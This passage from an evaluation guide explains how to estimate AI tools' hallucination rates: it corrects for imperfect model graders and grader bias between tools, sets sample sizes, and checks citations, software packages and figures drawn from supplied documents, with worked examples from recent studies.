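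Here, *f* is the flagged rate among *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. People have graded *m₀* sound answers and *m₁* faulty ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the number of answers, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example, if people grade a random 200 answers, about 182 of them sound and 18 faulty, the margin is about ±4.8 points. More than half of the variance comes from not knowing the specificity exactly, so having the model grade thousands more answers would help less than having people check more sound ones. The denominator shrinks as the grader gets worse, which makes every term larger.

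*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written peer reviews, uses the correction. GPT-5.4 classified whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used these figures to correct the model's counts over 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the model was equally accurate on all of them, which the study lists as a limitation.

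### Prediction-powered inference

In another method, prediction-powered inference, the model grades every answer and people grade a random sample of them. The evaluator then uses the difference between the two sets of grades on that sample to correct the model's total, without having to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

Suppose the model flags 12% of 1,000 answers as wrong. In a random sample of 200 of those 1,000 answers, it flags 13%, and people find errors in 9.5%. The model has overstated the error rate by 3.5 percentage points on the sample, so subtracting 3.5 points from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8.5% for the whole set.

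The same calculation can start from the human graders' error rate, which was 9.5% in the sample. The model grader flagged 13% of the sample but only 12% of the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more errors than usual. The evaluator therefore subtracts one percentage point, which gives 8.5%. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies this correction by a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. If the model grader is poor, the weight approaches 0 and the estimate stays near 9.5%.

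Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the model's grades add. If people grade *m* of *N* answers, the result is about as precise as if they had graded this many:

m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

Here, *ρ* is the correlation between the people's grades and the model's. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and a true error rate of 8.75%, *ρ²* is about 0.48. People's grades on 200 of 1,000 answers then count for about 326. The approximate margins for the same example are:

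| Method | What it estimates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flags, uncorrected | 12% | ± 2.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 8.75% | ± 4.8 |
| People's grades on 200 answers, alone | 8.75% | ± 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.75% | ± 3.1 |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but its range does not include the true value. The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse here than ignoring the model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more precise than that correction. The older correction has an advantage when the human-graded answers come from a different mix of work. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

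Prediction-powered inference needs people to grade a random sample of answers, not answers picked because they are convenient or look suspicious. No one should adjust the automated grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes on that sample, because the grader would then look more accurate than it is.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-graded items for each condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. For hallucination rates, 30 is often too few. If 3% of answers contain an error, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing none, in which case the evaluator learns nothing about what the grader misses.

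When errors are this rare, it can be more efficient to have people check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, they might confirm errors in 74 of the 120 flagged answers. If they also find three errors in a random 200 of the 880 unflagged answers, the estimate for all 880 is about 13, which brings the estimated total to 87 faulty answers, or 8.7%. The estimate of 13 is rough because it rests on three cases, but the 74 confirmed errors need no correction for the model's mistakes, and their types can be added directly to the profile.

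### When the grader is harder on one tool

A grader's raw scores would usually still rank tools correctly if it made the same mistakes on every tool, but its accuracy can depend on the tool. The studies Arawjo cites found that model graders tend to favour their own answers and answers that are longer or more confident.

In the invented example below, tool A makes more errors than tool B, and A's errors are harder to spot. The specificity is 0.95 for both.

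| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Flagged rate | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Corrected with an average sensitivity of 0.75 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| Corrected with each tool's own sensitivity | 10% | 8% |

The flagged rates rank the tools in the wrong order. Applying the same correction to both widens B's apparent disadvantage from 1.3 points to 1.9. The ranking is right only when each tool's rate is corrected separately.

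Fiedler found a real case of this. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, and used two larger models as graders. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

| Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
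| Prediction-powered inference, separately for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The first two methods gave the wrong winner, with margins that excluded a tie. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but made the lead about three times too large. These errors arose because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma 3, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4, where 0 means the grader's verdict carries no information. For Qwen, the figures were 0.38 and 0.53. The Mistral Large result shows that choosing a grader from a third company does not guarantee fairness. Gemma 4 also marked down the model from its own family, so a shared maker does not always lead to favouritism.

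This was the worst case Fiedler describes in detail. In mathematics, the two models scored almost the same and the graders were more accurate. Separate prediction-powered corrections came within 1.2 points of the truth there, but raw grades still showed Qwen leading by about four points.

A grader can agree closely with people overall and still lead to false findings of a difference between systems. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Researchers often call a score of 0.81 "almost perfect", yet tests on the grader's raw grades found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

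He also simulated a grader that rewarded length. The grader gave equal scores to two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, although the terser version was actually 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. Human grades on 15 items per version were enough to recover a 1.43-point lead for the terser version, and nobody had to know that length had caused the error.

An evaluator comparing two tools should therefore have people grade a random sample of answers from each. The graders should not be told which tool produced an answer, though they may recognize it from the style. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with margins. If these figures are low or clearly differ between the models, the evaluator should weaken the conclusion rather than choose the correction that gives the most welcome result.

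### How many answers a margin needs

A tool that makes no errors in 300 answers could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because a tool with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in 300 answers. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. If the grader catches only 85% of errors, the limit for 300 answers rises to about 1.2%.

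When there are few errors, the margin is also lopsided. Six errors in 300 answers is a rate of 2%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 4.3%. This range is a Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate in small samples.

Comparing tools takes more answers. To distinguish a true error rate of 6% from one of 10%, an evaluator needs about 720 independent answers per tool. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. The figure assumes accurate grading and a different set of questions for each tool. If both tools answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, fewer answers are enough, because the difficulty of the questions affects both tools similarly. The International Network advises calculating these numbers before the test.

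Counting claims instead of answers can make a sample look larger than it is. An answer that misreads its source may contain several false claims with the same origin, so five claims from one answer are worth less than five from separate answers. With equal numbers of claims per answer, the effective sample is:

number of claims / [1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how alike claims from the same answer are in being right or wrong. For 300 answers with five claims each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,500 claims carry about as much information as 680 independent ones. *HalluHard* samples up to five claims from each of 300 answers for every subject except programming. Those answers come from 100 conversations, three from each, and a model can repeat an earlier mistake within a conversation, so the effective number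 of claims could be even lower.

An evaluator can account for this without estimating the correlation by resampling whole answers or conversations instead of claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples papers. It draws 82 papers at random from its 82, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result with all the pairs from those papers. It repeats this 10,000 times, varying the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, and the range is the middle 95% of the results. With few papers or answers, the range may be too narrow, and Arawjo advises against most forms of resampling for fewer than 100 items.

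All these margins reflect chance variation in which questions were drawn and how the answers were graded. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Here that population is the organisation's future requests, and the margins apply to it only if the questions are a fair sample of those requests. The margins also leave out the effect of rewording a prompt or switching to another grader, so they are usually too narrow, as Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

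### Too many cells

A profile with seven error types and four tasks has 28 cells. If two tools were identical and the evaluator tested each cell at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be about 76%, assuming the cells were independent. Someone who searched the table for the largest gap would probably find a false difference and could easily think of an explanation for it.

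In Arawjo's example with real data, a small model sorted support tickets using eight different prompts, which gives 28 pairs to compare. With 20 tickets, choosing the prompt with the highest score meant picking an inferior one 43% of the time. Margins that allowed for all 28 comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97% of samples, though most of the other prompts were not ruled out.

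The simplest way to allow for many comparisons is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 28 cells, the difference in each cell has to be significant at about 0.18%. This keeps false alarms rare but requires far more answers to detect real differences, especially for types of error that occur once or twice in a hundred answers. Less strict corrections exist for results that tend to be correlated, as they are when both tools answer the same questions.

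Fewer comparisons are usually better. Before seeing any results, the evaluator can write down the three or four cells that would change the decision and use most of the questions to test them. A law firm might list invented references in research answers and wrong dates in contract summaries. Rare error types can share a column until there are enough errors to separate them. A striking gap in any other cell is a reason to test that task again with new questions.

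## Testing for invented sources and sources that do not support the claim

A cited claim needs two checks. In the reference check, a grader looks up the source and compares its title, authors and date with the citation. In the support check, the grader reads the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Fan and colleagues give an example of an error that only a support check would catch. The claim is that OpenAI's SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge, and the cited source is the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA's designers wanted questions whose answers do not change.

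Software can do most of the work of checking that a reference exists in about a second. Checking that the source supports the claim takes a person several minutes and some knowledge of the subject, so testers may be tempted to stop once they know the references are real.

### Checking that a source exists

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. The models had no web search. Each prompt was a request for at least eight papers with full details, covering either the most influential work on a topic or recent advances. Naser ran each prompt three times.

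Naser's software then looked for 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored each citation's best match out of 100. The title accounts for up to 60 points, the authors' surnames for 20 and the year for 20. The headline results count every citation that scores below 80 as hallucinated, but Naser also gives the rates for a threshold of 65:

| Model | Citations | Scoring below 80 | Scoring below 65 |
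|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

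The worst model's rate is five times the best model's with the threshold at 80, and about two and a half times with it at 65. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5-nano dropping from second to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last. The paper's text describes the top three and bottom two as unaffected, but its table contradicts this. Claude Haiku 4.5 is at or near the bottom at both thresholds, although it had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

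The lower threshold is probably more accurate. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check 75 citations from each score band. It judged all 75 of those scoring 80 or more to be real, 71 of those scoring from 65 to 79, and 8 of those scoring below 65. The middle band matters most because it holds 58.3% of the citations that the headline results count as hallucinated. Weighting the three results by the size of each band gives an overall failure rate of about 17%, close to the 17.4% from the threshold of 65 and well below the 41.7% from the threshold of 80. The check was small and no person confirmed the model's verdicts, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a result of 71 out of 75.

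The scoring formula helps explain why citations of real papers can fail. It compares titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both. Suppose a real title has 12 different words and the model omits a subtitle containing six of them. The title then earns 30 of 60 points, and the total is only 70 even if the authors and year are right. The formula can also be too lenient. If the title and year are exact but every author is wrong, the citation still passes with 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 points. An evaluator who uses a score like this should have a person check citations on both sides of the threshold.

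### Differences by field, date and model

At the threshold of 80, the failure rate was 26.6% for AI and language processing, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that models were trained on more of the AI literature, much of which is free online, than of the structural engineering literature, which appears mostly in subscription journals.

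References also failed more often when the prompt asked for recent work (74.1%) than when it asked for foundational work (55.0%), and this was true of every model. An engineering firm that wants the latest research could therefore see a higher failure rate than a model's average suggests.

Both rates are well above the overall 41.7%, so the remaining citations must have failed much less often. They probably came from other prompts, shown in Naser's appendix, that gave the model a list of real papers and told it to pick five, which is much easier than recalling titles from memory.

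This matters most for the two GPT-5 models. The response counts imply about 600 list prompts per model, or about 3,000 papers picked from lists. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 citations in total, so perhaps 500 came from memory. If all of its picks from lists passed, its 406 failures would be about three-quarters of the citations it produced from memory. That assumption is extreme, but the overall failure rate of 11.4% is clearly not a safe estimate of how often GPT-5-mini invents references when someone asks for a reading list. Naser has released the citation data, so others may be able to separate the two kinds of prompt.

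Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models gave few references because they learned in training to cite only when confident. If so, this is a useful form of abstention, though a librarian who asked for eight papers may find one insufficient. Evaluations should therefore report the number of references per answer alongside the failure rate per reference.

The GPT-5 models also made different kinds of errors. Across all ten models, most failed citations closely resembled a real paper. Of these failures, 58.3% scored from 65 to 79, 31% from 50 to 64, only 4.7% from 30 to 49, and the other 6.0% lower. Naser calls citations in the 30–49 band "distant chimeras" because they only loosely resemble real work. These made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model.

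This difference would affect users, because someone with a slightly garbled title can usually find the paper in a minute, while someone with a chimera may search for a paper that nobody wrote. It is also evidence that models can differ in the type of reference failure as well as the number, but it isn't strong evidence because 37% of GPT-5-mini's failures is only about 150 citations, both unusual models have the same maker, and their mix of recalled and copied references was probably unlike that of the others.

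The audit does not establish one of its broader conclusions, that models hallucinate citations only because users request them. Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for references, but those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite anything. The models followed that instruction, so the result does not show what they would do without it.

### Screening references cheaply

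Invented references tend to change from one run to the next. In Naser's audit, 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between different models can serve as a similar filter. The list prompts may have inflated the 88.9% figure, since a model choosing from the same real papers will often choose the same ones. Repetition also doesn't help identify real but obscure papers that come up only once.

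Naser also trained a classifier to spot bad references from their wording alone. Given one hallucinated and one confirmed citation, it ranked the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% on average for models left out of its training data. Hallucinated citations listed fewer authors, and 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. However, the classifier was trained on labels set at the threshold of 80, so it may partly have learned to recognise real papers that are hard to match. A database search took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation, so most organisations can look up every reference instead.

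References that pass can still make a poor reading list. The confirmed works in the audit had median citation counts from about 360 to more than 1,000, depending on the model, while 50 to 100 is typical for these fields. Between 77% and 92% were open access, compared with roughly half of all published research. A researcher using such a list would miss much of the less-cited work and many papers behind paywalls.

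### Checking that a source supports the claim

HalluHard, whose grader opens full sources, tests for both invented sources and sources that do not support the claim. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues based half of the research questions on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with between 5 and 30, all published by 2023 so that the models could have seen them in training. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

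On the research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar reference failure rates when they could search the web, at 6.4% and 7.0%. Their support failure rates were 51.6% and 29.5%. These figures overlap, because the grader's instructions mark a claim as unsupported whenever its reference fails. Subtracting the reference failures from the total share of faulty claims leaves the claims that cite a real source incorrectly:

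| Research questions | Reference failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures by 77%, but the share of all claims that misreport a real source barely changed, partly because more claims now had a real source to misreport. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%. A vendor who measured only reference failures could advertise the 77% reduction even though the total share of faulty claims fell by 30%.

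The difference between the two models, 46.2% versus 22.6%, is too large to be due to chance. It would be more than three times its standard error even if each of the 100 conversations behind a row counted as a single observation.

The reason for the gap is less clear. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT more often found research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference in support failures. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model may have little more than a title and an abstract to go on. The grader may also find an encyclopedia article easier to check than a long paper.

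Someone who wants a quick, reliable overview should prefer the tool with fewer support failures, whatever the reason for the difference. A university department that accepts only primary literature can't draw the same conclusion. It should tell both tools to cite research papers, make sure they can open PDFs, and test them again.

### How the ranking changes with the task

The comparison gave different results in other subjects. The figures below are the share of claims that were faulty, except in programming, where they are the share of answers with at least one invented element.

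| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

With search, Claude did much better in research and medicine, the two were close in law, and GPT did much better in programming. Search halved GPT's hallucination rate in programming but did not improve Claude's. A software company that relied on the published averages, 30.2% for Claude and 38.2% for GPT, would choose the wrong tool. Those averages also have no clear meaning, because they combine shares of claims with shares of answers.

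The programming gap appeared in all four languages tested. With search, GPT's rates ranged from 11% in Python to 18% in Elixir and R, and Claude's ranged from 22% in Python to 32% in Elixir and Scala. These results call for caution because humans checked the grading for research and law but not for programming, where an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, judged each answer as a whole.

Both models date from late 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so these rates are no longer a sound basis for choosing a tool. The rates are still good evidence that two tools can have similar rates of reference failure but very different rates of support failure, and that a ranking in one subject may not hold in another.

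Conversation length and the reasoning setting also affected the results. In law, research and medicine, error rates rose in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off later repeated 20% of the incorrect references from its first answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. Repetition at these rates can't explain every later error, and some follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming, error rates fell over a conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower.

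Without search, turning on low reasoning cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate was 33.5% with medium reasoning and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across the three reasoning levels. More reasoning also produced more distinct references for a grader to check.

### Invented software packages and functions

Programmers face a similar problem with packages, bundles of ready-made code they install from public registries. If a model names a package that does not exist, the error is much like a reference failure, while calling a function that a real package lacks is more like a support failure.

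HalluHard separately counts inventions in installation commands, package imports and the use of functions. For example, pandas, a package for data analysis, has no "read_jsonl" function, but the name looks plausible because pandas has similar ones. Fan and colleagues found that invented functions were more common than invented imports or installations. They suggest that function names, like paper titles, appear widely on the web, while details of how a function behaves usually appear only in full source texts.

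These questions follow the method of *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which looked only at package names. In that study, the rate of invented packages depended on the model, its size, the programming language and how specific the request was. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard coding test, tended to invent fewer packages.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. Those models are now old, but it is still a concern that they repeated their errors. When Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

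That makes repetition a poor filter for packages, even if it works for academic references. It also creates a security risk, because an attacker can find a name that models often invent, register it and fill the package with malicious code. A lookup will then confirm that the package exists. An organisation should compare package names with an approved list and have someone check the age, maintainer and history of any package not on it.

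### Legal research products as an early test of whole tools

Most of these studies tested models, but a law firm buys a product that combines a model with a search engine and a legal database. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such products in 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, fixed their method in advance, and had people grade the answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

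The products hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. This was still far more than the marketing suggested, since LexisNexis had advertised linked legal citations that were free of hallucinations. Linking to a real case prevents an invented citation, but the case may still not support the answer. Westlaw's product, for example, attributed a statement to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that the rules do not contain.

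Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated in about 17% of answers, but they were not equally useful. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

HalluHard later took most of its legal questions from this study. With web search, GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 still had faults in about a third of their cited legal claims. Fan and colleagues counted claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, so the results don't show that general models in late 2025 were as bad as the worst legal product of 2024. The later test also used general web search, so it can't show whether the legal products have improved, and a firm considering one would need to test the version currently offered.

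### A protocol for testing citations

The following procedure applies both checks to a tool that staff will use to find and cite sources.

1. Collect about 300 requests that call for sources. Spread them across the organisation's fields, and include both recent and older material.
2. Run each request with the settings that staff will have, and add one or two follow-up questions where staff would normally ask them. Do not add an instruction to cite, or not to cite, unless it will be part of the finished tool.
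3. Record how many references each answer gives, how many requests the tool declines and how many factual statements have no citation.
4. Choose one cited claim at random from each conversation, so that the claims are independent.
5. Look up the reference by its DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) if it has one, and then by title in at least two databases. For law, use official court and legislation sites where possible. Have a person search for anything that does not match exactly.
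6. If the reference is correct, have a person who does not know which tool produced the claim open the source and find the relevant passage. Record whether it supports all, part or none of the claim.
7. For code, install the packages on an isolated machine, compare them with the approved list and run the code.

The lookup software needs its own test to measure how often it rejects real references and accepts false ones. A tester can take 100 references from the organisation's library, alter the authors, year or title in half of them, and run all 100 through the software. The genuine half should include some old works, some in other languages and some without their subtitles.

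The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Fan and colleagues told their grader to reject a reference if any detail was wrong. This rule is sensible for a court filing, where a wrong page number may annoy a judge, but harsh for a reading list. A practical compromise is to count wrong authors or a wrong title as reference failures, and to record small errors separately when the citation still identifies a single source.

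A failed search does not prove that a source doesn't exist. In one legal example, the HalluHard grader rejected a real US appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers online. A person found the case and confirmed that the citation was correct. Testers should therefore mark a source as nonexistent only after someone has searched the place where it ought to be.

The support check is hardest when a source supports only part of a claim. In another legal example, a model cited a court's opinion on the trademark "Fish-Fri" for a general rule about when puns count as descriptive. The automated grader accepted the claim because the opinion discusses the name's phonetic spelling, but the human grader rejected it because the opinion contains no such general rule. The human verdict is safer to follow, since a lawyer who repeated the claim would attribute to the court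 a rule it never stated. In the profile, this error would go under "overstated interpretation" rather than the general column for support failures.

Checking whether the sources support 300 claims would take about 25 hours at about five minutes per claim, the pace of the two postgraduates who labelled HalluHard's research claims. A second person should independently check at least 50 of the 300.

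Suppose the evaluator finds 15 reference failures among the 300 claims, a rate of 5%. Another 25 claims cite sources that nobody can open, mostly because of paywalls. The graders read the sources for the remaining 260 and find that 52 claims (20%) lack full support, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The 25 unopened sources should not be counted as either supporting or failing to support their claims, but they add uncertainty. The rate among the 285 would be 18% if all 25 supported their claims and 27% if none did. When that difference would change the decision, paying for access to the 25 sources is a better use of money than running more questions.

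## Testing for wrong numbers and unsupported statements about supplied documents

When staff give a tool a contract or a set of accounts and ask about it, the grader can check the answer against the same document. This makes grading quicker than for web-search answers, where the source may be behind a paywall. The grader still needs to be careful, because a wrong figure often appears in the document too, one row or column away from the right one.

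### Five kinds of wrong number

The code book has a single category for wrong numbers. If these errors are common, the category is worth splitting into five, because each kind of error needs its own check.

| Kind | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wrongly | 5,978 instead of 5,798 | Search the document for the figure. |
| Wrong row or period | Nine months' profit given as the third quarter's | Find the cell and compare its row and column headings with the claim. |
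| Miscalculated | Growth as a share of the new value instead of the old one | Redo the calculation from the source figures. |
| Wrong unit | Thousands read as millions | Read the table's header and notes, then convert both figures to the same unit. |
| Invented | A headcount from a report that gives none | Search for the figure, then see whether any calculation from the document produces it. |

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Microsoft's test of three chat products on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. One answer put a company's 2025 revenue at $2,949 million, but the annual report gave $2,977 million. The paper calls this a hallucinated value, but a grader could also call it a copying error. A workable rule is to label a figure as invented only if the document gives no value for that item.

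Another task was to divide operating cash flow of $945 million by deferred revenue of $1.76 billion. The model divided by a $16 billion figure from a different line and got about 0.06 instead of 0.54. Shaik and colleagues count this as a computational error, but the division was right, and "wrong row" would be a more useful label because it identifies the lookup as the step to check. They also note that one such mistake can make every later figure that depends on it wrong. The grader should label the first wrong figure and mark the rest as consequences, so that one bad lookup isn't counted as several errors.

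### Finding the figure and doing the sum

Models often make mistakes before they do any arithmetic. For *TaTToo* (2025), experts sorted 500 wrong answers to questions about tables. The model had used the wrong row in 14.8%, used the wrong column in 10.4%, miscalculated in 11.2%, and made unit errors in 15.0%. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), only 5 of 100 sampled errors on financial documents were purely arithmetical, and the most common problem was misreading the document. In *TABVERSE* (2026), many lookup errors were plausible values from the right column but the wrong row.

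Other tasks produce a different mix of errors. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), errors in extracting numbers stayed rare at every level of difficulty, while wrong formulas became more common on harder questions. A deployer should expect more formula errors when staff ask for ratios from a short table than when they look up figures in 200-page reports.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) goes further and rules out weak arithmetic as the main cause of wrong numbers in financial summaries. It attributes the errors to models writing text that isn't closely tied to the source. The evidence for this is thin, because the better of two models got only 32% of 50 calculations to within 1% of the right answer.

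Figures from the wrong period deserve particular attention. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asked AI agents for 500 single figures from a financial database. The best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on, got 90.8% right. Of its 46 errors, 29 were figures for the wrong period and nine were for the wrong line item. One question asked for revenue in the financial year that ended in March 2023. The database labels that year 2022, but the agent looked up 2023 and got the wrong year's revenue. Accuracy was about 96% for companies whose year ends in December, but 65% on 17 questions about companies whose year ends in March.

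Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which runs the database, and they blame its undocumented labels more than the model. The error is therefore one of the tool as a whole, and a sentence explaining the labels in the tool's instructions might prevent much of it. Documents can cause similar errors. In an example from *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a model had to compare third-quarter profits across years, but for the earlier year it used the total for the first nine months instead of the third-quarter figure.

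### Whether models differ in the numbers they get wrong

Few studies count numerical errors by type for each of several models, and those that come closest deal with finance. A hospital should not assume that their results apply to laboratory reports.

*FinChain* (2025) provides one of the clearest comparisons, testing six models on the same 200 questions. One model used invented information in 34 answers (17%) and made unit or precision errors in 4 (2%). Another used invented information in 1 answer (0.5%) and made unit or precision errors in 12 (6%). The difference in invented information is far too large to be chance, but the difference in unit or precision errors could be. In one answer, a model assumed that a company had 500 million shares and used that number to calculate its market value. The questions are synthetic calculations, so the results show that models can differ in this way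 but not how often they would do so with real accounts.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the relevant passages from real US company filings and asked 7,500 questions about a single passage, several companies or several years. It sorts errors into 13 types but compares them between groups of models, not individual models. On questions about several companies or years, models with extra financial training made fewer errors of precision, units and calculation than general open models, but hallucinated more.

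Part of the first difference may be due to empty answers, which contain no numbers that could be wrong. On comparisons between companies, 37% of the finance models' answers were empty or off-topic, against 24% for the general open models. The error counts also tend to be high, because Jiang and colleagues kept any error type that at least one of three model graders reported.

In the same study, Fin-R1, one of the finance models, was the most accurate of all 17 models on single passages, with 57.5% right against 43.0% for GPT-5 with web search. On comparisons between companies, Fin-R1 got 3.3% right and GPT-5 got 43.6%. Human experts scored 92.4% on single passages and 82.7% on comparisons. A bank that tested only single passages would have chosen Fin-R1 and missed how poorly it compares companies.

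*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* measures skills rather than errors, and the models' ranking again depends on the skill. On one set of questions, Gemini 3.1 scored 85% at putting figures on the same reporting basis, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Claude 4.5. Claude scored highest of the three at understanding financial terms, with 79%, slightly ahead of Gemini.

File format matters as well. Shaik and colleagues tested their three products in April and May 2026, and asked about details such as table cells, charts, headers and links:

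| Share of expected facts in the answers | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.5% | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 68.7% | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 61.0% | 64.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 were almost level on Excel and PowerPoint but 23 points apart on Word. GPT-5.5 did especially badly on hyperlinks (6%) and page headers (17%), perhaps because the product lost them when it converted the file. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were also both about 40 points less accurate on long Word documents than on short ones.

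These figures are not hallucination rates, because an answer is marked down as much for leaving out a fact as for getting it wrong. The graders also saw only a list of expected facts, not the document, so they could miss an extra, invented number.

Scans and photographs are harder still for models to read. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 928 questions about real images of tables. Gemini 3 Pro got 67.9% right, and no other model reached 50%. Accuracy was lower for cells further down or further across the table. An organisation that works from scanned invoices should therefore record errors on them in a separate row of its profile.

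### Right facts, overstated conclusions

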